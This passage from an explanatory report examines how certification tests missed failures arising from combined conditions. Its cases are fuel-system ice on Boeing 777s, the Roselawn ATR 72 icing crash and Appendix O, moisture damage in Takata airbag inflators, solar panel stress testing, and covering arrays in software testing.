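In March 2009 the FAA replaced its directive with one that required the burst of climb thrust two hours before the descent instead of three. In July 2009 the European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to fit the redesigned heat exchanger to these 777s within 6,000 flying hours or by 1 January 2011, whichever came first. The FAA followed in 2010 with a directive that covered several engines in the Trent family. Ice had also caused two losses of thrust on Airbus A330s with Trent 700 engines.

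The first directive came within a year of the accident, while the new bird test came more than 14 years after Flight 1549. Directives can be faster because they deal with particular aircraft or engines and can start with temporary measures, but they do not set a general requirement for future designs. The FAA reports no further events of this kind on 777s with the redesigned part. Since only two had occurred before, the tests at −44 °C are stronger evidence that the fix works than the lack of further events.

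### Later research and the unchanged rule

The AAIB also asked the FAA and EASA to study how ice forms, builds up and comes loose in fuel systems. EASA commissioned one research project on water in cold fuel and another on the release of ice. Airbus supplied data for the second project from its own tests, which *Ice accretion and release in fuel systems* (Lam and Woods, 2018) describes. The ice was typically about 2 millimetres thick, and pores made up about 90% of its volume. Its structure depended heavily on how the testers added the water, which supports the AAIB's concern that ice made on a rig may differ from ice formed in flight.

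Lam and Woods also calculated how much drag from the flowing fuel it takes to pull the ice off a pipe wall. They measured this as shear stress, the force along the wall per unit of area:

| Share of the ice that comes off | Shear stress needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 15.3 pascals |
| 50% | 20.7 pascals |
| 75% | 26.1 pascals |

These stresses are tiny. The middle value is about the pressure of a 2-millimetre layer of water. They are also close together, which helps to explain why so much ice can come loose at once. The drag on a pipe wall in turbulent flow rises roughly with the square of the flow rate, so increasing the flow by about 30% would raise the share of ice released from a quarter to three quarters.

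In 2008 the AAIB recommended that the FAA and EASA review their certification requirements to make sure fuel systems could tolerate a sudden release of ice. As of December 2025, the wording of the US rule, section 25.951(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations, had not changed. Section 25.951 was last amended in 1990.

Lam and Woods report that after the accident the authorities required Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce to analyse and test icing on aircraft with Trent engines. The FAA can apply the words "most critical condition" to a newly discovered risk without amending them. However, a manufacturer reading only the rule would still not learn that its tests should let ice build up at low flow and then release it.

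Industry guidance is the more natural place for that kind of detail, and SAE has revised its guidance since the accident. It issued a new edition of its recommended test procedure for aircraft fuel systems in 2012, and in 2018 it was preparing a separate procedure for engines. Its background guide, titled *Considerations on Ice Formation in Aircraft Fuel Systems* in the 2006 edition, has become *Considerations on Ice Formation in Aircraft and Engine Fuel Systems*. The broader scope makes sense because on Flight 38 ice formed in the aircraft's pipes and blocked an engine component, but the new title does not by itself establish a test for the build-up and release of ice.

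## Aircraft icing: the certified envelope and the 1994 Roselawn accident

The US rule on ice in aircraft fuel leaves the manufacturer to find the most critical temperature, but the rules on ice that forms on the outside of an aircraft set numerical limits based on measurements inside clouds. In October 1994 an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after flying through drops far larger than those limits covered. The FAA took about twenty years to extend its rules to such drops, and manufacturers still lack proven ways to test for the largest of them.

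### An envelope based on measured clouds

Cloud drops can stay liquid well below 0 °C and freeze when they hit an aircraft. The ice that forms depends mainly on the temperature, the size of the drops and the liquid water content (the mass of liquid water in each cubic metre of air). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 25* (2016) limits all three jointly, so the highest water content that a manufacturer has to consider depends on the other two. Very cold clouds seldom hold much liquid water, for instance, so a manufacturer does not have to consider the highest water content at the lowest temperature. The envelope is therefore smaller than it would be if each variable were limited separately.

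In *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)*, Jeck (2002) traces the limits to the late 1940s, when researchers at NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, flew rotating cylinders through clouds and measured the ice that collected on them. In the early 1950s they and the US Weather Bureau estimated a "probable maximum" water content for each temperature and drop size, meant to cover 99% of cases. The limits have been in the regulations since 1964. One set is for layer clouds, which can stretch for long distances, and another is for heaped convective clouds, which are narrower.

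For a layer cloud at −10 °C with a median drop diameter of 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), the limit is 0.6 grams of water per cubic metre, averaged over 17.4 nautical miles (32 kilometres). The median here means that half of the water is in larger drops. A long stretch of cloud is rarely so wet throughout, so for a flight through 100 nautical miles of cloud the engineer multiplies the limit by 0.46, which gives 0.28 grams per cubic metre. The aircraft can still meet more water in total, because one square metre of its front would sweep through about 19 kilograms in the shorter cloud and about 51 kilograms in the longer one.

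*Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, a paper by Hood and Douglas of Boeing that the Aerospace Industries Association published, cites FAA guidance that Appendix C was intended to include 99% of icing conditions. According to Jeck, however, the 99% refers to the water content at a given temperature and drop size. It does not establish how often drops are too large for the envelope, which for layer clouds ends at a median diameter of 40 microns.

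Drop size also affects how much of the wing the manufacturer protects. Small drops tend to follow the air around a wing, while larger ones carry straight on and can strike further back. According to Jeck, engineers conventionally use a drop size of 40 microns, which he calls arbitrary, to calculate how far back ice can form. If an aircraft meets much larger drops, ice can form on unprotected parts of the wing.

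### The loss of Flight 4184

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184 was flying from Indianapolis to Chicago when air traffic controllers put it in a holding pattern. Its wings had de-icing boots, rubber strips along the front edge that inflate to break off ice. The NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002) reports that for the 24 minutes before the crash, the aircraft circled at 10,000 feet with its flaps, the panels at the back of the wing that add lift, extended to 15 degrees. It flew in and out of freezing drizzle and freezing rain. Some drops were more than 100 microns across, and some were as large as 2,000 microns (2 millimetres). The drops left a ridge of ice behind the boots and in front of the ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips that roll the aircraft. The crew did not know about the drizzle or the ridge.

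The controllers then cleared the flight down to 8,000 feet, and the pilots retracted the flaps. According to *Wx Watch*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, this increased the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. As the angle passed 5 degrees, the ailerons suddenly moved without a command from the pilots. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right. The pilots tried to recover, but the aircraft rolled over again and crashed, killing all 68 people on board.

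Investigators attributed the sudden movement to an aileron hinge moment reversal. The air separated from the wing's upper surface behind the ridge of ice. This reversed the force that normally held the aileron's rear edge down, pushing the edge up. A raised aileron reduces lift on its wing, which makes the wing drop.

Keeping the wings level would have taken 60 pounds (27 kilograms) of force on the control wheel. The NTSB found that this was within the certification standard, but that pilots would probably not recover in time if the force came suddenly, without warning or training. The standard limited how much force pilots might need, but the danger came from that force combined with surprise.

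### Weather outside the envelope and a vulnerable configuration

Only one of the main conditions in the accident was clearly outside Appendix C:

| Condition | On Flight 4184 | Relation to the certified envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Drop size | Up to 2,000 microns | Far outside: the median could be at most 40 microns |
| Length of hold | 24 minutes | Shorter than the 45 minutes that engineers usually assume |
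| Flaps | Extended, then retracted | Part of the aircraft's configuration, which the weather limits do not cover |
| Ailerons | Air forces could move them | A feature of the design |

Extended flaps let a wing produce the same lift at a lower angle of attack, which exposes more of its upper surface to drops. Retracting them raised the angle until the ridge of ice disturbed the air over the aileron. As with the fuel ice on British Airways Flight 38, the ice formed under one condition and caused the problem under another. A test in large drops with the flaps in a single position could have missed it.

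Engineers could have tested for the aileron weakness without freezing drizzle by fixing an artificial ridge to the wing and increasing the angle of attack. The NTSB concluded that flying this kind of manoeuvre with both clean and iced wings could help prevent similar accidents. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the NTSB also reported that ATR had encountered these reversals while developing its aircraft. In the late 1980s ATR had added vortex generators, small vanes that keep air flowing along the surface, so that the ailerons would become unstable only at a higher angle of attack. French investigators disputed the NTSB's factual account.

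The main dispute was whether anyone should have foreseen the accident. *Roselawn Accident*, a review by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, lists five earlier icing incidents involving the ATR 42, a smaller model, between December 1988 and January 1994. The FAA believed the rolls in those incidents came from a stall, a general loss of lift, and not from the ailerons. The French investigation agency, the BEA, wrote that Flight 4184 had spent a long time in conditions well beyond any aircraft's envelope, and that nobody had anticipated the mechanism before the tests done after the crash.

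The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) put most of the blame on the French aviation authority and on ATR, which hadn't told airlines enough about known effects of freezing precipitation. It listed the FAA's failure to account for icing conditions outside Appendix C as a contributing factor. The NTSB also thought the accident might not have happened if the FAA had done more about icing recommendations it received in 1981.

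After ATR and the French authority petitioned for changes, the NTSB revised its finding on the earlier incidents. It concluded that they had demonstrated the effect of ice behind the boots, so ATR would have been wise to study which combinations of icing type and aircraft settings could cause such behaviour. This is a fair reading of the evidence. No rule required ATR to test in freezing drizzle, because it was outside the certified envelope, but five incidents in just over five years were a good reason to investigate it.

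### Twenty years to Appendix O

The FAA issued airworthiness directives for existing aircraft, instructing crews to switch on ice protection at the first sign of ice and explaining how to recognise severe icing and leave it safely. New design rules took much longer. The FAA gave the task to its rulemaking advisory committee in 1997, published a proposal in 2010, and issued *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), which took effect on 5 January 2015. Like the bird test, the rule applies to new designs.

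The eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* defines the added conditions. In freezing drizzle the largest drops measure 100 to 500 microns, and in freezing rain they exceed 500. The drizzle limits extend up to 22,000 feet and the rain limits up to 12,000, so the altitude of Flight 4184's hold is within both. Over distances other than 17.4 nautical miles, the engineer multiplies the water content by

S = 1.266 − 0.213 × log10(H)

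where H is the distance in nautical miles. Over 100 nautical miles, S is 0.84, compared with 0.46 in the Appendix C example. The new rule therefore assumes that large-drop conditions stay nearly as wet over long distances.

Large drops are hard to find, so the data behind these limits are limited. Hood and Douglas report that research aircraft collected 48,301 half-minute measurements in icing, about 400 hours in all. Researchers could use only about 5% of them, mainly because ice crystals distorted the others. The limits for clouds with a median drop diameter above 40 microns rest on just 640 measurements, about five hours of flight. Only about six of those would exceed a 99% limit, so the researchers estimated that limit with extreme value analysis, which uses a sample to estimate rarer values. Some public commenters raised a similar objection about the data. The FAA replied that the full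 collection of data was statistically similar to the data behind Appendix C.

### Which aircraft must comply, and how

The main requirement, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022), applies when a maker seeks approval for flight in icing and the aircraft either weighs less than 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) at take-off or has reversible flight controls. Reversible controls have a direct mechanical link between the pilot and the control surface, so air forces on the surface can move the pilot's controls. The ATR 72 fits both descriptions. The maker can choose among three options:

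| Option | What the aircraft must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Detect and exit | Detect any Appendix O conditions, then fly safely while leaving all icing |
| Partial approval | Fly safely in a chosen part of Appendix O, detect anything beyond it, then leave all icing safely |
| Full approval | Fly safely in all Appendix O conditions |

Even the detect-and-exit option requires the maker to work out how ice from large drops would affect the aircraft. The calculation starts with ordinary ice already on the aircraft, then adds the ice that builds up before detection and during the two minutes allowed for the crew to react. It then assumes the aircraft crosses one cloud of large drops and one ordinary icing cloud, each 17.4 nautical miles wide. At 180 knots, each crossing takes just under six minutes. This option's safety depends heavily on quick detection, which the crew of Flight 4184 did not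 have.

The NTSB, EASA, the Canadian authority and some manufacturers objected to the weight limit, arguing that sensitivity to ice depends on features such as the size of the wings and control surfaces, which do not vary consistently with weight. The FAA agreed that these features matter but kept the limit because heavier aircraft had no accidents or incidents linked to large drops, and the projected cost of including those aircraft exceeded the benefit. The FAA can impose a special condition if a heavier design has novel features that make it more vulnerable.

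*Icing Certification* reports that EASA added its own Appendix O in Europe in 2015. Hood and Douglas explain that the exception for heavier aircraft exists only in the United States, Canada and Brazil. EASA instead allows comparative analysis, in which the maker argues that a new aircraft is similar to older ones. The older fleet must have made at least two million flights without an accident or serious incident in large-drop icing.

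Two million flights without an accident provide limited evidence about safety in large drops, because most flights never meet them. With that record, we can be 95% confident that the overall accident rate is below about 1.5 per million flights. But if one flight in 1,000 meets large drops, the record contains only 2,000 relevant encounters, and at the same confidence level the accident rate in those could be as high as one in 670. The method also requires the new aircraft to resemble the old ones in whatever protected them, which is hard to establish if nobody has measured the ice that formed on the old ones.

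### Requirements ahead of the tools

More than ten years after the FAA adopted Appendix O, no aircraft had shown direct compliance with it, according to Hood and Douglas. Existing designs can rely on the weight exception or on comparison with older aircraft. Neither is a sound basis for approving a radically different design, such as one with long, thin, strut-braced wings, so its maker would have to show direct compliance.

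Direct compliance is hardest for clouds with a median drop diameter above 40 microns, particularly freezing rain. Large drops in an icing wind tunnel lag behind the air and fall under gravity. They can also be 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, so they may not be supercooled when they hit the model. The water content can be up to four times the upper limit in Appendix O. Researchers have estimated that solving the temperature and movement problems for drizzle alone would require a narrowing section about 175 metres long ahead of the model.

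Computer models predict so much ice on large airliners that, if the predictions were right, accidents should already have happened. Hood and Douglas give three possible reasons for the absence of accidents: the models may overpredict the ice, large aircraft may have features that protect them, or the margin from Appendix C may be enough. Deciding among these would require measurements of large-drop ice on a large airliner, and Hood and Douglas know of none. The only flight campaign they found that tried to record the size and shape of such ice used a Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft.

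Combining conditions adds to the difficulty. For landing, Appendix C requires the maker to consider ice from three successive phases of flight. For an aircraft with partial approval under Appendix O, Hood and Douglas count nine steps, some of which add ordinary ice on top of large-drop ice. These mixtures are closer to how ice built up and did harm on Flight 4184, but they found no data to check whether models can predict them.

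The FAA heard many of these complaints before it issued the rule. It acknowledged in 2014 that few validated tools existed for freezing rain, but concluded that manufacturers could comply by combining the available methods with engineering judgement. *Compliance of Transport Category Airplanes with Certification Requirements* (2014) gives guidance on doing so. The FAA said flight tests in natural icing might be necessary for approval in all Appendix O conditions until the tools improved.

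Hood and Douglas call this approach unrealistic. A large airliner takes six to ten years and billions of dollars to develop, and its maker needs to know the effects of ice before settling the shape of the wing. As Boeing employees, they are not neutral on whether the present rules are reasonable, because Boeing would benefit from easier ones. Their point about timing is still strong, since a flight test at the end of development may reveal a problem when it is very expensive to fix.

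European research projects have spent more than €24 million on these conditions, mostly on drizzle. In one project, researchers tried to improve the simulation of drizzle in six wind tunnels and made progress in only one. Another project tested ice detectors in flight, but not in freezing rain. As of August 2026, the text of Appendix O had not changed since the FAA adopted it in 2014.

Manufacturers have proposed interim methods, including standard artificial ice shapes that would stand in for ice from large drops. A manufacturer could then test the same shape at many flap settings and angles of attack without reproducing freezing rain. This would deal well with the role that aircraft configuration played in the Roselawn accident. But regulators would have to decide the shapes' size and position on the wing with almost no measurements from large aircraft to guide them.

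## Airbag inflators and solar panels: heat and moisture over years

Heat and moisture can take ten years to damage a product, while the ice on Flight 4184 formed in less than half an hour. A laboratory that tests heat and moisture together therefore also has to speed up the damage. Takata's airbag inflators and one family of solar panels passed tests that compressed years of wear into weeks or months, then failed in service from damage the tests had not reproduced.

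### How a Takata inflator bursts

An airbag inflator is a steel canister in the steering wheel or dashboard. In a crash, an igniter lights a booster propellant, which lights the main propellant, and gas from both flows through vents into the bag. From 2000 the Japanese supplier Takata sold inflators whose main propellant, pressed into wafers or tablets, contained ammonium nitrate.

Pure ammonium nitrate changes its crystal structure at about 32 °C, and the repeated changes in volume can crack a propellant wafer. According to Takata's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), submitted to the US road safety regulator, its engineers added potassium nitrate to prevent this. The German laboratory Fraunhofer ICT examined propellant from recalled inflators and found that the crystal structure was still stable. The ruptures came from a different process, which needs both moisture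 and temperature cycles.

According to *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, written for the regulator in 2016, moist air seeps past the inflator's seals over several years. Once water makes up more than about 0.1 to 0.2% of the main propellant's weight, daily warming and cooling make small crystals merge into larger ones, leaving pores and channels between them.

Blomquist reports that heat alone dries the propellant and does not cause the damage, while Takata found that moisture without ageing does not change how fast the propellant burns. Both separate effects in the interaction formula are close to zero, so almost all of the damage comes from the interaction.

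The problem takes years to appear because the booster propellant absorbs water before the main propellant does. Once the booster has absorbed about 2% of its weight in water, the main propellant starts to gain water faster. The booster also releases water in a hot car, and Takata found that rupture rates rose in vehicles where the passenger airbag regularly got hotter than 60 °C. Among inflators without known manufacturing faults, the earliest rupture came about 7.5 years after production.

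Sound propellant burns from the surface inward. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) gives the burn rate r at pressure P as

r = a × P^n

where a and n are constants for the propellant. The gas produced is proportional to the burning area A times r. If the gas escaping through the vents is proportional to P, the two balance when

P is proportional to A^(1/(1 − n))

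For new propellant near its normal peak pressure, n is about 0.5, so the pressure rises with the square of the burning area. Hot gas entering the pores of an aged wafer ignites it from within. If this enlarged the burning area by 50%, the pressure would rise from its usual peak of about 40 megapascals to 90, which is within the range of 80 to 100 at which housings burst. Aged propellant can also keep an n of about 0.8 at high pressure, in which case a 15% increase in burning area would double the pressure. These figures are rough because the pressure in a real deployment changes too quickly to settle. In one test that Blomquist cites, the burning area grew 4.75-fold almost instantly.

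### What the investigations found

Takata first looked for production faults and found some, including propellant that its presses had not compacted enough. It recommended a limited recall in 2008 and widened it as inflators outside the recalled batches ruptured. In 2013 a consultancy calculated that significant amounts of moisture could get into some passenger inflators over long periods in hot, humid conditions.

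Several laboratories then investigated the cause. Takata hired Fraunhofer and Pennsylvania State University, Honda hired the engineering firm Exponent, and ten carmakers jointly hired the rocket maker Orbital ATK. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had Blomquist review their work, and he found that they agreed on the cause. Orbital ATK concluded that a rupture needs three things together: ammonium nitrate propellant without a drying agent, long exposure to high-temperature cycles with moisture present, and seals that let moisture in. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) adds that the propellant degrades even in inflators without manufacturing defects.

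Takata and the carmakers, who had money at stake in the result, paid for the laboratory work, but data from returned inflators support its findings. When Takata test-fired inflators of one design from one car model, 8.5% of those from Broward County, in south Florida, failed, compared with 1.6% of those from Duval County, in the north. The vehicle mattered too. In another comparison of a single design, 2.9% of the inflators tested from one car model failed and none of the 9,264 tested from another did, although differences in age may explain part of that gap.

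Exponent combined weather records with a model of moisture entering and leaving the inflator. It estimated how long the inflator type with the highest rupture rate would take to become dangerous:

| City | Climate | Years until risk of rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | Hot and humid | 8.3 |
| Houston | Hot and humid | 9.0 |
| Phoenix | Very hot and dry | 11.8 |
| Washington, DC | Warm, humid summers | 12.6 |
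| Detroit | Cool | 14.5 |
| Denver | Cool and dry | 19.1 |

Phoenix has hotter summers than Miami, but an inflator lasts longer there because the air is dry. The model fits the first ruptures of this type in the most humid region, which occurred in the ninth year. Its estimates are sensitive to how much water the propellant contained when it left the factory. If that was 0.12% instead of 0.05%, as Takata's specification once allowed, the estimate for Miami falls to 6.4 years.

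As of July 2026, NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States from these inflators. At least 400 people had allegedly been injured, and carmakers had recalled about 67 million airbags.

### Why the inflators passed their tests

Carmakers, not the US government, specify how to test inflators. Federal crash standards limit the forces on dummies when a whole car hits a barrier, but they don't test how an inflator performs after ten years in Florida's heat and humidity. The US industry's common specification, SAE International's *USCAR24 USCAR Inflator Technical Requirements and Validation* (2004), appeared four years after Takata began production, so the earliest designs had to meet individual carmakers' requirements.

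In 1998 Takata baked samples of its propellant at 107 °C for up to 816 hours, compared with the 400 carmakers generally asked for, and put them through up to 305 cycles between −40 and 105 °C, compared with the usual 200. It found no significant change. In 2005 it tested a newer propellant against USCAR-24 and a Japanese carmaker's specification that the industry considered the strictest. Those tests included heat ageing, thermal shock and a sequence of environmental stresses, but did not combine high humidity with temperature cycles.

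The temperature cycles dried the inflators out, so adding a humidity test to the programme would not necessarily have helped. When a hot inflator moves to a cold test chamber, the pressure inside it drops and it draws in the cold air around it. At −40 °C, a cubic metre of air can hold only about 0.1 grams of water vapour, compared with about 30 grams at 30 °C. Fraunhofer compared inflators that had been through carmakers' tests with inflators from cars in Florida. The tested inflators' propellant held only 50 to 60% as much moisture in one inflator chamber and 30 to 50% as much in the other. Takata calculated that nearly 40 times as much water enters an inflator over its life as during the tests.

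Here a lower minimum temperature protected the product, although engineers normally treat it as a harsher test. The most extreme cycle therefore did not do the most damage. The laboratories that did produce pores added moisture to the propellant and cycled it between temperatures just above freezing and about 70 to 90 °C.

In 2016 Takata reported thermal shock tests on one type of passenger inflator, with different amounts of water added to the propellant. It checked the inflators after 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 cycles:

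| Water in the propellant | Cycles at which inflators without a drying agent ruptured |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (none added) | 2,000 |
| 0.37% | 1,000 |
| 0.67% | 200 |

A damp inflator could therefore burst in a 200-cycle test that one in its factory condition could easily pass. Inflators of this type that contained a drying agent did not rupture until 4,000 cycles.

A laboratory could have combined moisture with temperature cycles and still underestimated the danger by running the cycles too fast. When Fraunhofer ran fast cycles on damp wafers, crystals grew at the surface but not in the core, probably because the water had no time to get there. The wafers burned faster at medium pressures, but their burn rate dropped at high pressures, where the burn rate of propellant from old cars kept rising.

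Takata had some warning in 2007 and 2008, when its newer propellant failed validation tests and an outside expert suggested that temperature cycles were moving moisture to the surface and changing the crystals. Takata lowered the permitted moisture and added a drying agent to the new inflators, but it blamed water left over from manufacturing and did not at first consider water entering from outside. As with the odd results in the Boeing 777's certification tests, engineers attributed signs of a real hazard to a narrower cause.

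Takata also misreported results. Its final report to the carmaker omitted three inflators that ruptured in validation tests in May 2000. Takata's engineers traced the ruptures partly to the way they milled one ingredient, and inflators without the milled ingredient passed a repeat of the tests. An honest report would have given the carmaker reason to examine the design more closely, though the tests were still too dry to expose the later problem.

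### Drying agents and the revised specification

NHTSA responded mainly by removing the product. A 2015 order required Takata to phase out ammonium nitrate inflators without a drying agent and set further penalties if it signed new contracts for ammonium nitrate inflators of any kind. Takata, Fraunhofer and others in the industry also began discussing a specification closer to conditions in real cars. The industry had revised USCAR-24 in SAE International's *USCAR24-2* (2013), before the laboratories agreed on the cause, and revised it again in SAE International's *USCAR24-3 USCAR Inflator Technical Requirements and Validation* (2023). SAE says only that the 2023 edition sets performance and validation requirements, which is not enough to show that the tests now reproduce the damage.

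A drying agent delays the damage until the agent is saturated with water. In 2016 Takata estimated that this would take 12.5 years in the worst case and 35 in the best. The estimate looks reasonable so far. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contain a drying agent, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*. Honda's were mostly 2012 and 2013 models from hot, humid places. None of the inflators had ruptured, but both companies had seen early signs of degradation.

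### Solar panels and their separate test sequences

Solar panels have to withstand strong sunlight as well as heat, cold and damp, and buyers usually expect them to last 25 years or more. IEC 61215 is the main international standard for whether a panel design can survive outdoors, and IEC 61730 covers its electrical safety. A laboratory takes a batch of identical panels and sends them through different sequences. In the 2005 edition of IEC 61215, these were the main sequences for weather:

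| Sequence | Stresses, in order |
|---|---|
| Ultraviolet | A dose of ultraviolet light, 50 cycles between −40 and 85 °C, then 10 cycles of humid heat and freezing |
| Thermal cycling | 200 cycles between −40 and 85 °C |
| Damp heat | 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity |

No single solar panel goes through every test. The panel that spends 1,000 hours in damp heat gets no ultraviolet light, and a different panel gets only about as much ultraviolet light as it would in a few months outdoors. Nuclear laboratories at least put the same cable through each stress in turn.

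Around 2010, several manufacturers used polyamide, a plastic from the nylon family, for the backsheet, the layer that insulates the rear of the panel. The panels passed the standard tests, but many backsheets cracked after only a few years outdoors. Light, heat, oxygen and moisture had made the plastic brittle, and daily expansion and contraction then cracked it, often between the cells or along the metal ribbons that connect them. A new backsheet can stretch during thermal cycling, so cycling new panels does little to predict this cracking.

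Panels connected in a row can operate at 1,000 volts or more. Water in a crack lets current reach the metal frame, which can shock someone or start a fire. The inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid, often detects the leakage and shuts down, so owners also lose solar power on wet mornings.

### Testing the stresses together

Peter Hacke, Michael Owen-Bellini and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed combined-accelerated stress testing to find failures that nobody had predicted. They put small panels of a few cells under xenon lamps that simulate sunlight, in a chamber that also varies temperature and humidity, sprays water, bends the panels and applies a high voltage. The test runs through conditions based on different climates and seasons, including tropical heat and winter cold.

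The chamber cracked polyamide backsheets within months, in patterns similar to those seen in the field. It also cracked some backsheets made of another plastic, polyvinylidene fluoride, that had passed the standard tests. These results are good evidence that the method can catch a failure that separate sequences miss, but weaker evidence that it can predict when a panel will fail, because the researchers already knew how these backsheets behaved outdoors.

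Such a chamber is expensive and holds only a few small specimens at a time, for months, while an ordinary damp-heat chamber can hold many full-size panels. Small panels also bend differently from large ones. As with the military's combined tests, engineers may not know which stress caused a failure. Manufacturers worry that a harsh combination could cause a failure that would never happen outdoors.

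### Why one acceleration factor is not enough

Speeding up several stresses at once can also distort the balance between different kinds of damage. The Arrhenius equation, which nuclear laboratories use to age cables, gives the speed-up for a single reaction. Suppose heat slowly oxidises a plastic with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, and the panel's average working temperature is 45 °C, or 318 kelvins. In an oven at 85 °C, or 358 kelvins, the reaction runs faster by a factor of

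exp[(0.7 / 0.0000862) × (1/318 − 1/358)] ≈ 17

On this basis, 1,000 hours in the oven represents about two years outdoors.

Now suppose that water also reacts with the plastic, breaking its molecules apart. Outdoors, oxidation does 1 unit of damage a year and the water does 4. A dry oven speeds up only the oxidation. In 1,000 hours it does about 2 units of damage, which the panel would accumulate outdoors in less than five months.

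Making the oven as humid as the outdoor air restores the reaction with water, but the factor of 17 is still wrong. If that reaction has an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts, the same rise in temperature speeds it up only about five times. Damage then accumulates at 17 + 4 × 5, or about 37 units a year, compared with 5 outdoors. The true factor is about 7.5, so 1,000 hours in the oven represents about ten months outdoors, less than half of what the engineer calculated from heat alone.

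Raising the humidity, the light or the number of temperature cycles would change the balance again, so a chamber that combines them has no single acceleration factor. In Takata's case the hot oven removed the water altogether, so no amount of time in it would have represented even one year in Miami.

### What the solar standards have adopted

The IEC has so far mostly extended its test sequences. The 2016 edition of IEC 61730 added one in which the same panel goes through damp heat, ultraviolet light on the front, humid freezing cycles, ultraviolet light on the back and more freezing cycles. The 2021 edition of IEC 61215 added repeated bending before the thermal and freezing cycles. The bending can open cracks that the later stresses make worse.

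The IEC also published a technical report on sequential and combined stress testing, TR 63279, in 2020, and a specification for longer tests, TS 63209-1, in 2021. To test backsheets, the specification includes a repeated sequence of ultraviolet light, thermal cycles and humid freezing. It sets no pass mark, and buyers use the results to compare products. Neither document requires a combined test for certification. Under the 2021 edition of IEC 61215 and the 2023 edition of IEC 61730, a manufacturer can certify a panel without exposing any specimen to strong ultraviolet light, high humidity and temperature cycles at the same time.

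## Software: testing every small combination of inputs

Testing a solar panel under combined stresses in a chamber can take months, while a computer can run thousands of software tests in an hour. But software often has far more settings than a solar panel has stresses, so testers still can't run every combination. Researchers at NIST looked in records of past failures for a way to avoid running them all. If most failures need only a few particular values to occur together, testers can cover every small combination of values without running every complete combination.

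### How many factors a failure needs

Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covers medical devices recalled for software faults between 1983 and 1997. None of the faults had killed or seriously injured anyone. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Tests that change one input at a time would find this fault only if one of those two values was the normal setting.

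Many of the other faults were simpler. One device let the user set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without sounding a warning, which a single test could have revealed. The most complex fault, in a pump, occurred only when four conditions were true at once: the patient had requested a dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

Wallace and Kuhn could classify 342 of the recalls by type of fault, but only 109 reports had enough detail for them to count the conditions. The table compares those recalls with several earlier studies of software faults, using the ranges that Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) give in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*.

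| Factors needed | Medical device recalls | Range across fault studies |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 29–82% |
| Two | 32% | 6–47% |
| Three | 2% | 2–19% |
| Four | 1% | 1–7% |
| More than four | None | Fewer still |

The other data sets include a web browser, a web server, a NASA database and network security software. The largest number of factors needed to cause a fault was between four and six, depending on the data set. Server faults tended to need more factors than medical device faults. Kuhn says in *Our Research Program* that, in thousands of reports, NIST has found no failure involving more than six variables.

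Kuhn (2016) suggests a possible reason in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*. At a branch, what a program does next depends on a condition, such as "if the altitude is zero and the flow is low". In 7,685 branch and loop conditions from avionics software, the number of variables per condition followed a pattern similar to the number of factors per fault in untested software. Programmers seldom write conditions that depend on many variables, so a mistake in a condition seldom needs many particular values to show up.

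### How a covering array works

A covering array is a set of tests that includes, for any t factors, every combination of their values at least once. The array below covers every pair of values for three factors with three values each. It would suit Robinson's amplifier experiment for the Navy, which used all 27 combinations.

| Test | Temperature | Humidity | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | High |
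| 2 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | Low | High | Low |
| 4 | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 6 | Medium | High | High |
| 7 | High | Low | Low |
| 8 | High | Medium | High |
| 9 | High | High | Medium |

You can check this by picking one level from each of any two columns and finding the test that contains both. For example, high temperature and low vibration are together in test 7, and high humidity and high vibration are together in test 6. The nine tests contain three pairs each, covering all 27 pairs exactly once.

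The array leaves out 18 of the 27 full combinations, including the one with all three conditions high. An engineer who suspected that this combination would cause a failure would have to add it as a tenth test.

An array this small also makes failures harder to diagnose. If only test 9 fails, the cause could be any of its three pairs of values or all three values together. Testers can list the combinations that occur in a failing test but in no passing one, then run a few more tests to find which one causes the failure.

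The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 full combinations. They form 120 groups of three settings, each with eight value combinations, for a total of 960. Each test covers 120 of these, one from each group, and NIST's textbook example covers all 960 in 13 tests. For the eight conditions at three levels in the first section, an array of about 15 tests can cover all 252 pairs of values, compared with 273 tests for the one-at-a-time and corner plans together.

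### Why the number of tests grows as it does

Suppose each factor has v values, and testers want to cover every combination of values for every set of t factors. Any t factors have v^t combinations, and each test covers only one of them, so the testers need at least v^t tests. Covering all triples takes at least 8 tests if each factor has two values and at least 1,000 if each has ten.

Adding factors costs much less, because each test covers combinations of the new factors at the same time as the old ones. A calculation with random tests shows the pattern. A random test misses a given combination with probability 1 − 1/v^t, so N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. If there are M combinations to cover, the average number missed is

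M × (1 − 1/v^t)^N

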